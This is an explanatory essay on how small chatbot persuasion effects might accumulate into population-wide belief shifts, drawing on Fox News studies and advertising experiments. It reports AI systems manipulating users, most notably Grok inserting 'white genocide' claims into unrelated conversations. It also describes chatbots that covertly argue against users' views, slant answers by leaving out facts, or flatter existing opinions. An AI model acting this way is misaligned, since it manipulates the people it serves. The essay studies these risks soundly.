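# From small per-conversation nudges to population-level shifts in belief

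## How small effects could add up across a population

In recent years, many persuasion researchers have begun to study AI chatbots. In the usual experiment, they pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to argue one side, then compare their views with those of people who talked about something else. They often report the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary from person to person. If attitudes follow a bell curve, someone who starts at the average and moves up by one SD ends up above about 84% of the population. A move of a hundredth of an SD is far too small for that person to notice.

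Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI systems, many of them every day. If one conversation moves a person's belief by a hundredth of a standard deviation, how much could millions of conversations shift beliefs across a population?

Small effects add up to rather little if each person has only one conversation. If a million people each have one, and each moves 0.01 SD in the same direction, the average moves by 0.01 SD, just as it would with a thousand people. A larger audience increases the number of people affected but not the average shift. On a yes/no question that splits the public evenly, a 0.01 SD shift changes the result by about 0.4 percentage points, or a net 4,000 answers per million people. That could decide a very close referendum, but an ordinary poll would not detect it. The average will move further only if people have such conversations repeatedly and keep part of the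 effect from one to the next, or pass it on to others.

### The quantity and its parts

The effect of the nudges is the difference between a population's average belief and what it would have been if the same people had asked the same chatbots the same questions and received answers with no slant. Beliefs also change for other reasons. Support for a policy may rise during a recession while chatbots nudge people weakly against it, and comparing polls from before and after would then get even the sign of the chatbots' effect wrong. Comparing with a world without AI would measure a different effect, that of replacing other sources with chatbots, because a person who asks a chatbot about rent control might otherwise have read a newspaper with its own slant.

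The new effect that arrives in a given month is roughly a product of four terms:

new effect per month = share of people using AI × relevant conversations per user × per-contact effect × net direction

A conversation is relevant if it touches the topic at all. The per-contact effect is the average change in belief from one relevant conversation. Net direction is the share of relevant conversations that push toward one side minus the share that push toward the other, so it runs from −1 to 1.

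The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. If half of all adults use AI, each user has four relevant conversations a month, and each conversation shifts the user's belief by 0.01 SD, the average shift across all adults is 0.5 × 4 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.02 SD a month, where the 1 means that all the conversations push the same way. Because the terms are multiplied, the result is near zero if any one of them is, however persuasive the chatbot is in a laboratory.

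Retention and spillover also affect this monthly amount. Retention is the share of an effect that survives a given period, such as how much of January's shift remains in February. Spillover is the effect on people who never had the conversation but know someone who did. If users' influence on their friends and relatives adds a tenth, the total rises from 0.02 to 0.022, though models differ widely on how far such effects spread from person to person.

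### Receiving and accepting

A message can change a person's opinion only if the person receives it and then accepts it. The political scientist John Zaller built a model of public opinion around this point in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied it to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They measured acceptance by paying people to talk with a persuasive chatbot about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Support for the chatbot's position rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

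To gauge how many people would have such a conversation, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to do so. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, 130 million American adults would have about 1.1 million conversations, which would yield about 57,000 votes at 5 percentage points each. Averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement, the effect is about 0.04 percentage points.

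An outside campaign has to recruit its audience in this way. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, but reception still depends on the topic coming up. In both cases, the first two terms of the product describe reception, and the per-contact effect describes what happens after it.

Multiplying the average number of conversations by the average effect of each one can overstate the total shift if the people who talk most are moved least. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short summary of the theory, gives as its first axiom that people who engage more with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. The second axiom is that people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions only if they know enough to see the clash. Together these suggest that the people who have the most political conversations with a chatbot may also be the hardest to move. For example,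 if one group has seven relevant conversations a month at 0.005 SD each and another group of equal size has one at 0.015 SD, the averages are four conversations and 0.01 SD, and their product is 0.04 SD. The true average shift is (0.035 + 0.015) / 2 = 0.025 SD, so the product overstates it by 60%.

The second axiom has a mixed record, so the size of this correction is uncertain. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both axioms on the 1988 Canadian election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. As Zaller had predicted, reception rose with political awareness, and 65% of the most aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at accepting or rejecting them in line with their own values. In *What Nature and Origins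 Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller still defends the core of the model but accepts evidence that partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys and then give those positions little weight when they vote. A shift in average belief may therefore produce a smaller shift in votes, or none.

Experimenters can measure the effect of being assigned a treatment or the effect of receiving it, and confusing the two leads to bad forecasts. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of assignment, counting people who never received the treatment. The effect on the exposed, which statisticians call the complier average causal effect, is the average effect among people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. It equals the intent-to-treat effect divided by the amount that assignment raised exposure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez,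 Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Assignment to this chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD and raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the exposed was about 0.07 SD (0.034 / 0.51).

The division is valid as long as assignment affects beliefs only through exposure and doesn't cause anyone to miss an argument they would otherwise have encountered. A forecaster who multiplies the 0.034 by an exposure rate would be making a mistake, because that figure already includes people who never encountered an argument, and multiplying would count their lack of exposure twice. The 0.07 does need to be multiplied by the exposure rate, but it isn't a per-contact effect, since some of the exposed people had several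 of these conversations.

### Opposed nudges and common slant

Suppose each of a million users gets a push of 0.01 SD in a direction set by a coin toss. The pushes nearly cancel, leaving an average shift of around 0.00001 SD. With more users, the average shrinks further, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Now suppose many users' conversations share a common slant, so that 55% of the pushes go one way and 45% the other. The net push is 10% of 0.01 SD, so the average shifts by 0.001 SD, and adding more users doesn't reduce it.

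Chatbots are unusually well placed to push many people's beliefs in the same direction, because a single chatbot answers millions of people from one set of instructions, whereas newspapers, canvassers and relatives disagree with each other. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Few slants will be so crude, but a subtle one would reach users in the same way.

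Research on older media suggests that effects can also cancel out over time. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, followed a panel of American voters through the 1980 presidential campaign. He estimated that watching network television news lowered ratings of Jimmy Carter's competence by about 5 points on a 100-point scale between February and June, then raised them by about 4 points between June and September. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors near 3 points. If they are roughly right, regular viewers' ratings shifted noticeably in both directions but ended up close to where they would have been without the news. By contrast, Bartels thought consistent messages favouring one side were likely to produce sizable changes over time.

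Complete consistency is rare, though. Even during the Iran–Contra scandal, as Zaller notes in *Two-sided information flows* (1992), some Republican senators defended President Reagan, and such a weaker opposing message can partly offset a dominant one. For AI, the opposing message might come from a rival company's chatbot or from a spouse, so a realistic net direction is noticeably below 1.

The direction of persuasion also affects how to interpret experiments. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each participant's own position, so supporters of a basic income heard arguments against it and opponents heard arguments for it. Their 0.034 SD effect is movement toward whichever side the chatbot took. If a population were split evenly between the two camps and both moved equally, the average belief would not change. A chatbot that flattered everyone's existing opinion would also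 leave the average unchanged, but it would drive the camps further apart, and an estimate of the average would not show that harm.

### How a monthly nudge builds up

Call the accumulated shift at the end of a month the stock. Part of last month's stock survives and the new effects come on top:

next month's stock = retention × this month's stock + new effects

If the stock starts at zero, each month adds new effects *n*, and a fraction *r* of the existing stock lasts to the next month, then the stock is *n* after one month, *n* + *rn* after two, and *n* + *rn* + *r*²*n* after three. When *r* is below 1, the stock grows by less each month. It levels off at *n* / (1 − *r*), where the amount that fades each month, (1 − *r*) × stock, equals the amount that arrives, *n*.

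Advertisers have used this formula for decades under the name adstock. *Estimating Advertising Half-life and the Data Interval Bias* (Fry, Broadbent and Dixon, 1999) describes a version, which it traces to a 1979 article by Broadbent, in which this week's adstock is this week's advertising plus a fixed fraction *r* of last week's adstock. Practitioners usually express the fraction as a half-life, which is ln(0.5) / ln(*r*). A monthly retention of 40% corresponds to a half-life of about three weeks. Fry and colleagues also warn that analysts find longer-lasting effects when they use coarser data, such as monthly rather than weekly sales figures from the same campaign. Anyone who estimates the retention of beliefs from widely spaced surveys should expect a similar problem.

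With 0.02 SD of new effects a month and 40% monthly retention, the stock is 0.02 SD after one month, 0.028 after two and 0.031 after three. It levels off near 0.033 SD, so it is barely larger after two years than after three months. With full retention, the stock reaches 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 SD after 24 months and is still growing.

We can convert these figures into percentage points if we assume that a yes/no answer reflects an underlying attitude that follows a bell curve, and that people answer yes when their attitude is above some threshold. On an evenly split question, the threshold is at the average, where attitudes are most concentrated, so a small shift changes the most answers. A shift of 0.033 SD would change the share of people answering yes by about 1.3 percentage points, and a shift of 0.48 SD would change it by about 18. On a question that splits 90 to 10, the 0.033 SD shift would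 change it by only about 0.6 points.

The conversion from standard deviations to percentage points is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Velez and colleagues also tested a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. Under the bell curve, that would be a shift of 14 percentage points, but they measured 21 on a yes/no version of one of their questions. The difference is probably because they counted neutral answers as opposition, so a small move from neutral to support changed a no to a yes.

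| Retention from month to month | Stock after 24 months | Eventual level | Evenly split question, after 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.033 SD | 0.033 SD | 1.3 points |
| 80% | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 4 points |
| 90% | 0.18 SD | 0.20 SD | 7 points |
| 100% | 0.48 SD | no limit | 18 points |
| 40% in the first month, then no further fading | 0.20 SD | no limit | 8 points |

The last row, which may be the most important, does not follow the adstock formula. That formula assumes an effect loses the same fraction every month, but a belief may not fade that way. Suppose 60% of each month's effect disappears within a month and the rest is permanent. Each month then adds a permanent 0.008 SD, and the total after two years is six times what the formula gives, even though a follow-up survey at one month would find 40% retention in both cases.

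There is some theoretical support for this pattern. In Zaller's (1992) chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, people answer survey questions using whatever considerations are salient at that moment, and attitude change consists of adding new considerations, which permanently alters later answers. Just after a conversation, the chatbot's arguments have been added to a person's considerations and are still fresh in mind. They will probably become less salient quickly but remain among the considerations the person can draw on. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an effect of 13 points fell to 5, which is consistent with retention of about 40%, but a single follow-up cannot show what happened to the remaining 5 points afterwards.

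The formula also doesn't account for diminishing returns. The total reaches 0.48 SD only if conversations in the twenty-fourth month have as much effect as those in the first. Bartels treats an opinion as a weighted average of what a person already believed and what the new message conveys. On that view, repetition can bring someone up to the message's position but never past it, and the gains shrink as the gap closes. Marketing analysts handle the same problem by adding a second curve. Google's advertising model, Meridian, combines adstock with a separate function for saturation.

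### Accumulation or washing out

Some researchers expect small effects to add up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short talks with a persuasive chatbot shifted moral judgements. It concludes that with billions of people relying on chatbots, "even subtle effects can lead to large accumulative changes with time". Psychologists have made the same argument about small effects in general, notably Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2021) in *Small Effects*. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) found across 20 survey experiments that people change their political views in small steps in the direction of the information they receive, and he describes these changes as durable.

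Small effects can add up to a large shift only if people keep encountering the message, it consistently pushes beliefs in the same direction, later exposures work about as well as early ones, and much of each exposure's effect lasts. A large number of users does not guarantee any of these conditions.

Others expect little cumulative effect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and thinks getting people's attention is harder, which is an argument about reception. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, list mechanisms that would weaken the later terms described above. People may habituate, so that the tenth conversation does less than the first and the per-contact effect falls. They may notice the pressure and push back, which can reverse the effect's sign. Or their attitudes may return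 to something like a set point once the pressure stops, as happiness tends to after a change in circumstances, which would keep retention low.

Anvari and colleagues also examined how other researchers had used the argument of Götz and his co-authors. By February 2022 it had been cited 48 times, 31 of them to justify the importance of some effect, and none of the citing articles gave a reason why the effect might not matter. This criticism is fair, but the sceptical case needs evidence just as much. People plausibly habituate to a repeated slogan, but it is less obvious that they habituate to a slant that is worded differently each time and appears in answers to questions they chose to ask.

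Short studies can do little to show how much of the effect persists. In the worked example, the accumulated shift after two months is 0.028 SD with 40% retention and 0.040 SD with full retention. The difference of 0.012 SD is smaller than the standard error of 0.018 SD in Velez and colleagues' field experiment, which lasted about two months and had 2,566 people in its main comparison. After six months, the shifts would be 0.033 and 0.12 SD, and a study of the same size could detect that difference.

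## Partisan television and the long argument over media effects

Researchers have had only a few years to study chatbots, but they have argued about slanted television for decades. They have studied Fox News most closely. It has broadcast American news with a conservative slant since 1996, and its regular viewers watch it for hours a week, year after year. Studies of its spread suggest that it shifted election results. An experiment that changed what people watched for one month also shifted their opinions, but those opinions soon shifted back.

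### Eighty years of disagreement

Early research suggested that the media persuade few people. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. Only about 8% switched from one party to the other, and for most people the campaign reinforced a choice they had already made. Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) extended the point to the media in general. He argued that the media mostly strengthen existing views, because people choose messages they agree with, remember them selectively and discuss them with like-minded friends.

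George Gerbner thought a campaign was too short to study. His cultivation theory held that television shapes beliefs through a lifetime of exposure to the same picture of the world. He and his colleagues found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their risk of encountering violence than light viewers did. The differences were small. When Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of such studies in 1997, the average correlation was about 0.09, which means that a person one standard deviation above average in viewing would be about 0.09 standard deviations above average in the belief. Gerbner argued that a small influence on nearly everyone can matter a great deal, just as a drop of a few degrees in average temperature can bring on an ice age.

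That is a reasonable argument if television causes the difference, but heavy viewers also differ from light viewers in age, education and much else. Paul Hirsch reanalysed the survey data in 1980 and found that the associations largely disappeared once he controlled for several such characteristics at once. Gerbner also had almost no unexposed people to compare viewers with, because nearly everyone watched television. Researchers will have the same difficulty with chatbots if nearly everyone uses them.

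By 2008, Americans could choose among hundreds of channels and websites, and Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar predicted "a new era of minimal effects". They expected people to pick news that suited them or avoid news altogether, leaving few to persuade. Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010 that strengthening an attitude someone already holds is also an effect. To measure how much partisan news persuades people, researchers needed differences in viewing that the viewers had not chosen.

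### The Fox News rollout

American cable companies created such differences by accident. In the late 1990s they had room for only a limited number of channels, and Fox News had to negotiate with each company to be carried. Some signed early and others late, so neighbouring towns got the channel years apart. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used data on 9,256 towns, about 20% of which had Fox News by November 2000. They compared the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel.

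Before adjustment, Republicans gained less in towns with Fox (5.9 percentage points) than in towns without it (7.1 points). But the Fox towns were larger and more urban, and their cable systems had many more channels. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore adjusted for demographics and cable system size, gave more weight to towns with more voters, and compared towns within the same congressional district or the same county. Fox then appeared to raise the Republican share by 0.4 points in the district comparison and 0.7 in the county comparison. Since Fox was available to about a third of the population, they estimated the national effect at about 0.2 points, or 200,000 votes. They estimated the effect in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, at about 10,800 votes.

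These estimates are valid only if, after the adjustments, Fox's availability across towns was close to random. Several checks supported this. The 1996 vote did not predict which towns would get the channel, and voting had not shifted unusually before 2000 in towns that got it between 2000 and 2003. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races. Fox barely covered most of those races, so the gain suggests that viewers became more conservative in general, not just more favorable to Bush.

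The result is fragile, though. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in an earlier draft, which weighted small and large towns equally, left out four states and included 546 towns with unreliable data. They had good reasons for changing each of these choices, but the finding depended on the changes.

Better data later reduced the estimate. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, showed that the cable directory used in the study was badly out of date. Its publisher had updated only 22% of the entries between 1999 and 2000, and nearly 40% of the towns listed as lacking Fox had it. With corrected data, the effect was 0.36 points in the district comparison and 0.26 in the county comparison. One of the checks also looks worse, because in the district comparison, towns with Fox in 2000 had already moved 0.28 points toward the Republicans between 1992 and 1996, although Fox launched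 only a month before the 1996 election. That figure is imprecise and the true shift could be zero, but the estimate is nearly as large as the effect.

### From votes to a persuasion rate

Most people in a town with Fox never watched it, so the effect on viewers must be larger than the effect on the town. DellaVigna and Kaplan expressed the effect on viewers as a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who were reached and not already convinced. They divided the average effect on towns by the difference in exposure between towns with and without Fox, then adjusted for people who already voted the desired way and for people who did not vote.

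Suppose a share *d* of adults would vote Democratic without Fox, and Fox persuades a fraction *f* of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. Some of them would have voted Democratic and some would have stayed at home. If turnout is *t*, the gap in the Republican share of the two-party vote between towns with and without Fox is approximately

gap in vote share = *f* × *d* × gap in exposure / *t*²

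In 2000, *d* was 0.306 and *t* was 0.56. Solving for *f* gives

*f* = 1.02 × gap in vote share / gap in exposure

The adjustments happen to cancel almost exactly, leaving a simple ratio. The ratio depends on who counts as a viewer. One audience survey asked people whether they had watched a channel in the past week, while another used diaries and counted only people who watched for at least half an hour.

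| Comparison | Gap in vote share | Gap in exposure, by recall | Persuasion rate, by recall | Gap in exposure, by diary | Persuasion rate, by diary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same district | 0.42 points | 12.7 points | 3% | 3.7 points | 12% |
| Same county | 0.69 points | 8.6 points | 8% | 2.5 points | 28% |

So the same election results yield persuasion rates from 3% to 28%. A forecaster can use any of them, but must multiply it by exposure defined the same way. Multiplying a diary-based rate by the share of people who recall seeing the channel would overstate the effect more than threefold. The rates also describe the effect of up to four years of viewing, not of a single contact. A companion chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives a baseline of 4 to 8%. All these figures use the outdated cable directory.

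DellaVigna and Kaplan compared their persuasion rates with those from other research. Canvassers and phone callers had turned between 4% and 26% of the non-voters they reached into voters. In an experiment by Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan, the effect of free subscriptions to the liberal *Washington Post* implied a persuasion rate of 11% toward the Democrats. But people who received the conservative *Washington Times* also became more Democratic, though not by a statistically significant amount, so readers may not simply absorb a newspaper's slant.

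### Channel numbers and a world without Fox

Within a few years nearly every cable system carried Fox, so nobody could repeat the rollout comparison for later elections. Martin and Yurukoglu used Fox's channel number instead. People flipping through channels tend to start among the popular networks at the low numbers and stop before they get far, so they are more likely to come across Fox on channel 25 than on channel 65. Cable companies often assigned numbers in the order channels joined and seldom changed them. If the numbers are unrelated to local politics, they can serve as an instrument, something that affects votes only by changing how much people watch.

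Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation (about 17 positions) lower, households watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. As a result, the Republican vote share in those areas was about 0.3 percentage points higher in 2008. The best check on the method uses satellite subscribers, who all see the same national line-up. If cable companies had given Fox News low numbers in areas that already liked it, satellite subscribers there would have watched more of it too, and they did not.

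The 2.5 minutes are an average over all households, including those that never watch Fox, so the figure is not evidence that two or three minutes of slanted news can swing an election. The average would be the same if one person in sixty watched an extra two and a half hours a week and nobody else changed their viewing. Channel numbers rarely change, so the extra viewing had probably also gone on for years.

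The estimate amounts to about 7 points for each additional hour a week, but its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 15. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared only places within the same county, the interval included zero. They found no clear effect for MSNBC, a rival channel that adopted a liberal slant around 2006.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model to estimate what would have happened without Fox. In the model, people prefer channels close to their own politics and gradually move toward the position of whatever they watch. Someone who watches a channel for an hour a week over a year moves about 5% of the way to its position. Removing Fox from cable in the model lowers the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the growth in this effect to a rough doubling of time spent watching Fox and to the channel's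 move to the right.

The figure for 2008 requires a long extrapolation, because average viewing was about an hour a week, or 24 times the difference associated with channel position. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said that the large effect for Fox as a whole comes from scaling up these small differences. But people who come across Fox by chance are probably less committed than its regular viewers and easier to persuade. The model partly allows for this, since viewers who already agree with a channel shift little. Even so, it implies that Fox converted 58% of its initially Democratic viewers in 2000, which is hard to believe.

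The model also leaves out fading, so a viewer who stops watching keeps the new position until other channels or chance events change it. If persuasion does fade, each hour of viewing must have had a larger effect than it has in the model, and more of the total effect would disappear if people stopped watching.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and, in September 2020, offered 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% identified as Republican, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2022). The researchers quizzed the paid group on CNN's content to make sure they were watching. That group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

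These viewers had strong views and a familiar source of news, yet many of their opinions shifted. Compared with the control group, they were 5 points more likely to believe that people suffer from long COVID and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were also 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won.

Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as networks choosing what to report based on whether it helps their side. On this account, participants changed partly because they learned things Fox had left out. The title of the version published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, reflects this. A chatbot could also slant its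 answers by leaving out inconvenient facts, and checking each answer for false statements would not reveal the slant.

Broockman told The College Fix, a conservative news site, that participants went back to watching Fox and to their earlier political beliefs once the payments stopped. This is weaker evidence of natural fading than it seems, because participants were returning to a channel that they had watched for 14 hours a week and that pushed the other way. Some of the effect may have faded without help, and Fox may have reversed the rest. Separating the two would require an experiment that kept some participants away from both channels afterwards.

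The contrast during the month was also less sharp than "CNN instead of Fox" suggests. Truth or Fiction reports that the researchers did not explicitly tell the paid group to stop watching Fox, so some participants may have watched both. The experiment was too small to detect shifts in voting like those in the rollout study. With groups of this size, the standard error on a question that splits people 90 to 10 is about 2 percentage points, before any adjustment for their earlier answers.

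### Why the totals differ

The month of CNN had a large effect per hour. At 5.8 hours a week, the paid group watched about 25 hours, and the beliefs above moved by 5 to 13 points, or 0.2 to 0.5 points per hour. If watching Fox for an hour a week over four years, about 208 hours in total, moves the vote by 7 points, as the channel-number estimate implies, each hour contributes about 0.03 points. The comparison is rough because beliefs about current events are easier to change than votes, and Broockman and Kalla measured them soon after the viewing. But it suggests that Fox's large total effect came from small hourly effects over years of exposure.

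Steady exposure can also maintain an effect that would otherwise fade, since in the build-up formula the total levels off when new effects replace what is lost. This makes it hard to learn about retention from Fox. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that towns with Fox in 2000 had not lost their Republican gain by 2004, even though more than half of all towns had the channel by 2003. The early effects may have lasted, or people in those towns may still have been watching more. Martin and Yurukoglu suggest that the towns listed as having Fox in the outdated directory may have had it longest, which would explain why the old data gave larger estimates if effects build up over the years. They could not test this because their own records start in 1998.

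The studies also measure effects on different people. Broockman and Kalla studied committed viewers, who would not normally watch CNN without being paid. Channel numbers mostly affect casual viewers, and the rollout affected anyone who tried Fox once it arrived. PolitiFact reported Broockman's argument that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences do not want to watch anything else. This loyalty keeps people watching, but it also means that much of the audience already agrees with what it sees.

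In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, over ten simulated years in which people preferred like-minded news, opinion split further into two camps, raising a standard measure of polarization by about 2.5%. Without that preference, people of all political views watched Fox, and opinion as a whole shifted to the right. A general-purpose chatbot may be closer to the second case, because most people choose one for help with work or study rather than for its politics. A common slant would then reach many people who disagree with it, though for far fewer hours than Fox viewers spend on political news.

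Some of Fox's influence may also have passed through politicians and other media. Joshua Clinton and Ted Enamorado found in 2014 that members of Congress became less supportive of President Bill Clinton after Fox arrived in their districts. As Broockman and Kalla acknowledged, an experiment that pays 304 scattered people to watch CNN cannot detect such effects. The rollout comparison includes local effects, such as viewers persuading their neighbours, but misses national ones. If Fox pushed the whole Republican Party to the right, towns with and without the channel changed together, so the rollout figures could be too low.

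The 2000 election is still the firmest basis for a forecast because it requires the least extrapolation. About 17% of Americans watched at least some Fox in an average week, and after at most four years the channel had raised the Republican vote by roughly a third of a percentage point in the towns that had it. The national effect was smaller because many households could not yet get the channel. The 6-point estimate for 2008 may be right, but it depends on a model of how viewers choose what to watch and change their views, which nobody has tested over such a long period.

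## Online advertising and the difficulty of measuring small effects

DellaVigna and Kaplan had to rely on chance differences in cable contracts to measure the effect of Fox News, and their estimate shrank when others corrected the data. Online advertisers can choose at random who sees an ad, a day of ads costs them a cent or two per person, and they can often match the people who saw an ad to their later purchases. Even so, many large companies cannot tell whether their advertising makes or loses money. The effects they are looking for are about as small as the nudges a chatbot might give, and the same statistics apply to both.

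### Twenty-five experiments

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments by American retailers and brokerages. Each company showed online ads to randomly chosen people and withheld them from others. Most of the campaigns reached millions of customers, and together they cost $2.8 million, but the experiments gave very imprecise estimates of the return on investment, which is the profit from extra sales minus the cost of the ads, as a percentage of that cost. For the median campaign, the 95% confidence interval was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company with an estimated return of 25% could not rule out a loss of 25% or a gain of 75%.

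In an earlier draft of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), Lewis and Rao use a typical retail campaign to illustrate the problem. The ads cost 14 cents per person over about two weeks. If half the price of each sale is profit, the ads must raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even and by 35 cents to return 25%. The average customer spends $7 in that time, so 35 cents is a 5% increase. But customers buy rarely and spend a lot when they do, so the standard deviation of their spending is $75, and the effect is only 0.35 / 75, or about 0.0047 SD.

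Only ten of the 25 experiments could reliably detect any effect on sales from ads that broke even. Three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could reliably distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. To detect that 10% return, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. The median experiment for brokerages and other financial firms would have had to be more than 1,200 times larger, because a person either opens an account, which may be worth $1,000 to the firm, or brings in nothing.

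### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% and calculate how many people they need to reach it.

Suppose an experimenter puts *N* people in each of two groups, or arms, and compares the average outcome. The averages will differ a little by chance even if the treatment does nothing. The typical size of this chance difference is the standard error, which is √(2/*N*) if we measure everything in standard deviations. By the usual 5% standard, a result is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would pass that mark only half the time, because chance is as likely to push it down as up. For the estimate to pass 80% of the time, the effect must be another 0.84 standard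 errors larger, or 2.80 in all:

effect = 2.80 × √(2/*N*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *N* gives 15.7 / effect².

Experimenters can reduce the noise if they also questioned the same people beforehand. Someone who strongly supported a policy in March will probably support it in May, and the analysis can remove the part of the May answer that the March answer predicts. If earlier answers predict a share R² of the variation, only 1 − R² is left as noise, and the rule becomes

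people per arm ≈ 15.7 × (1 − R²) / effect²

For an effect of 0.01 SD, that is 157,000 people per arm with no earlier answers, or about 31,000 if R² is 0.8.

| Effect | People per arm, R² = 0 | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 785 | 314 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 8,700 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 78,500 | 31,400 |
| 0.003 SD | 1.7 million | 870,000 | 350,000 |

The required sample size grows with the square of the factor by which the effect shrinks. If only half the people in the treatment arm receive the treatment, the average effect of assignment is half as large and the experiment needs four times as many people.

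For the typical retail campaign, the rule gives about 720,000 people per arm to detect that ads returning 25% had any effect. Telling that return apart from breaking even is much harder, because the two differ by only 7 cents of sales per person. That is a fifth of the full 35-cent effect, so the experiment needs 25 times as many people, or 18 million per arm.

The best method advertisers have tried for reducing this noise is to control for past purchases, which cut the variance of sales by up to 40% in Lewis and Rao's experiments. Running an experiment for longer often makes the estimate less precise, because each extra week adds more random variation in shopping. Lewis and Rao show that another week reduces precision if its effect is less than half the average effect of the previous weeks. For example, if ads raise sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the third week is worth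 including only if ads raise sales by at least 1.75% that week.

### Missed effects and exaggerated ones

An experiment that is too small will usually miss a real effect. Lewis and Rao calculate that a company running an experiment with 200,000 people in total would fail to detect the 35-cent effect 74% of the time. A manager who took a null result to mean "the ads don't work" would cancel a campaign that was returning 25%. The confidence interval is a better guide than "no significant effect", because it shows whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

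Small experiments can also produce exaggerated estimates. In the same example, the true effect is only 1.04 standard errors, but an estimate must reach 1.65 to be significant in the test Lewis and Rao use. A positive estimate can be significant only if it is at least 1.6 times the true effect. Anyone who reads only the significant results of many such experiments will think advertising works much better than it does.

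Larger experiments have been better at detecting small effects. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) collected 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in late 2019 and early 2020, with a median of 7.4 million people each. For purchases, sign-ups and similar final steps, the median effect was 0.0036 SD, yet about 60% of the estimates were significantly different from zero. These were large campaigns by advertisers who had chosen to experiment, so they may not be typical. The "near impossibility" in the title of Lewis and Rao's draft seems too strong a description of measuring whether ads have any effect, though it fits the question of whether they are profitable.

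### Why adjustment does not replace an experiment

Most advertising campaigns have no randomised control group, but they produce large records of who saw an ad and who bought something. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that measures web audiences, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that measuring the effect of an online ad was "straightforward". His method was to compare the purchases of people who had seen the ad with those of people who had not, and he had found a 300% improvement this way.

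People who see an ad differ from people who don't. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary jewellery campaign. Soon after it starts, the platform's software detects that women buy the jewellery more often than men and begins to show the ads mostly to women. Comparing people who saw the ads with people who didn't then largely means comparing women with men, so the ads will appear to work even if they have no effect.

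Even slight targeting can create a difference in purchases much larger than a small advertising effect. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings $30 of profit, the ad breaks even when it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Lewis and Rao suppose that the people who see it already had a "10% higher" chance of buying, and conclude that this difference is 600 times the effect of the ad. Their figure is right only if they mean ten percentage points, which would require a lot of targeting. But if 1% of people would buy anyway, and viewers are a tenth more likely than others to be among them, the difference is 0.1 percentage points, still six times the effect of an ad that breaks even.

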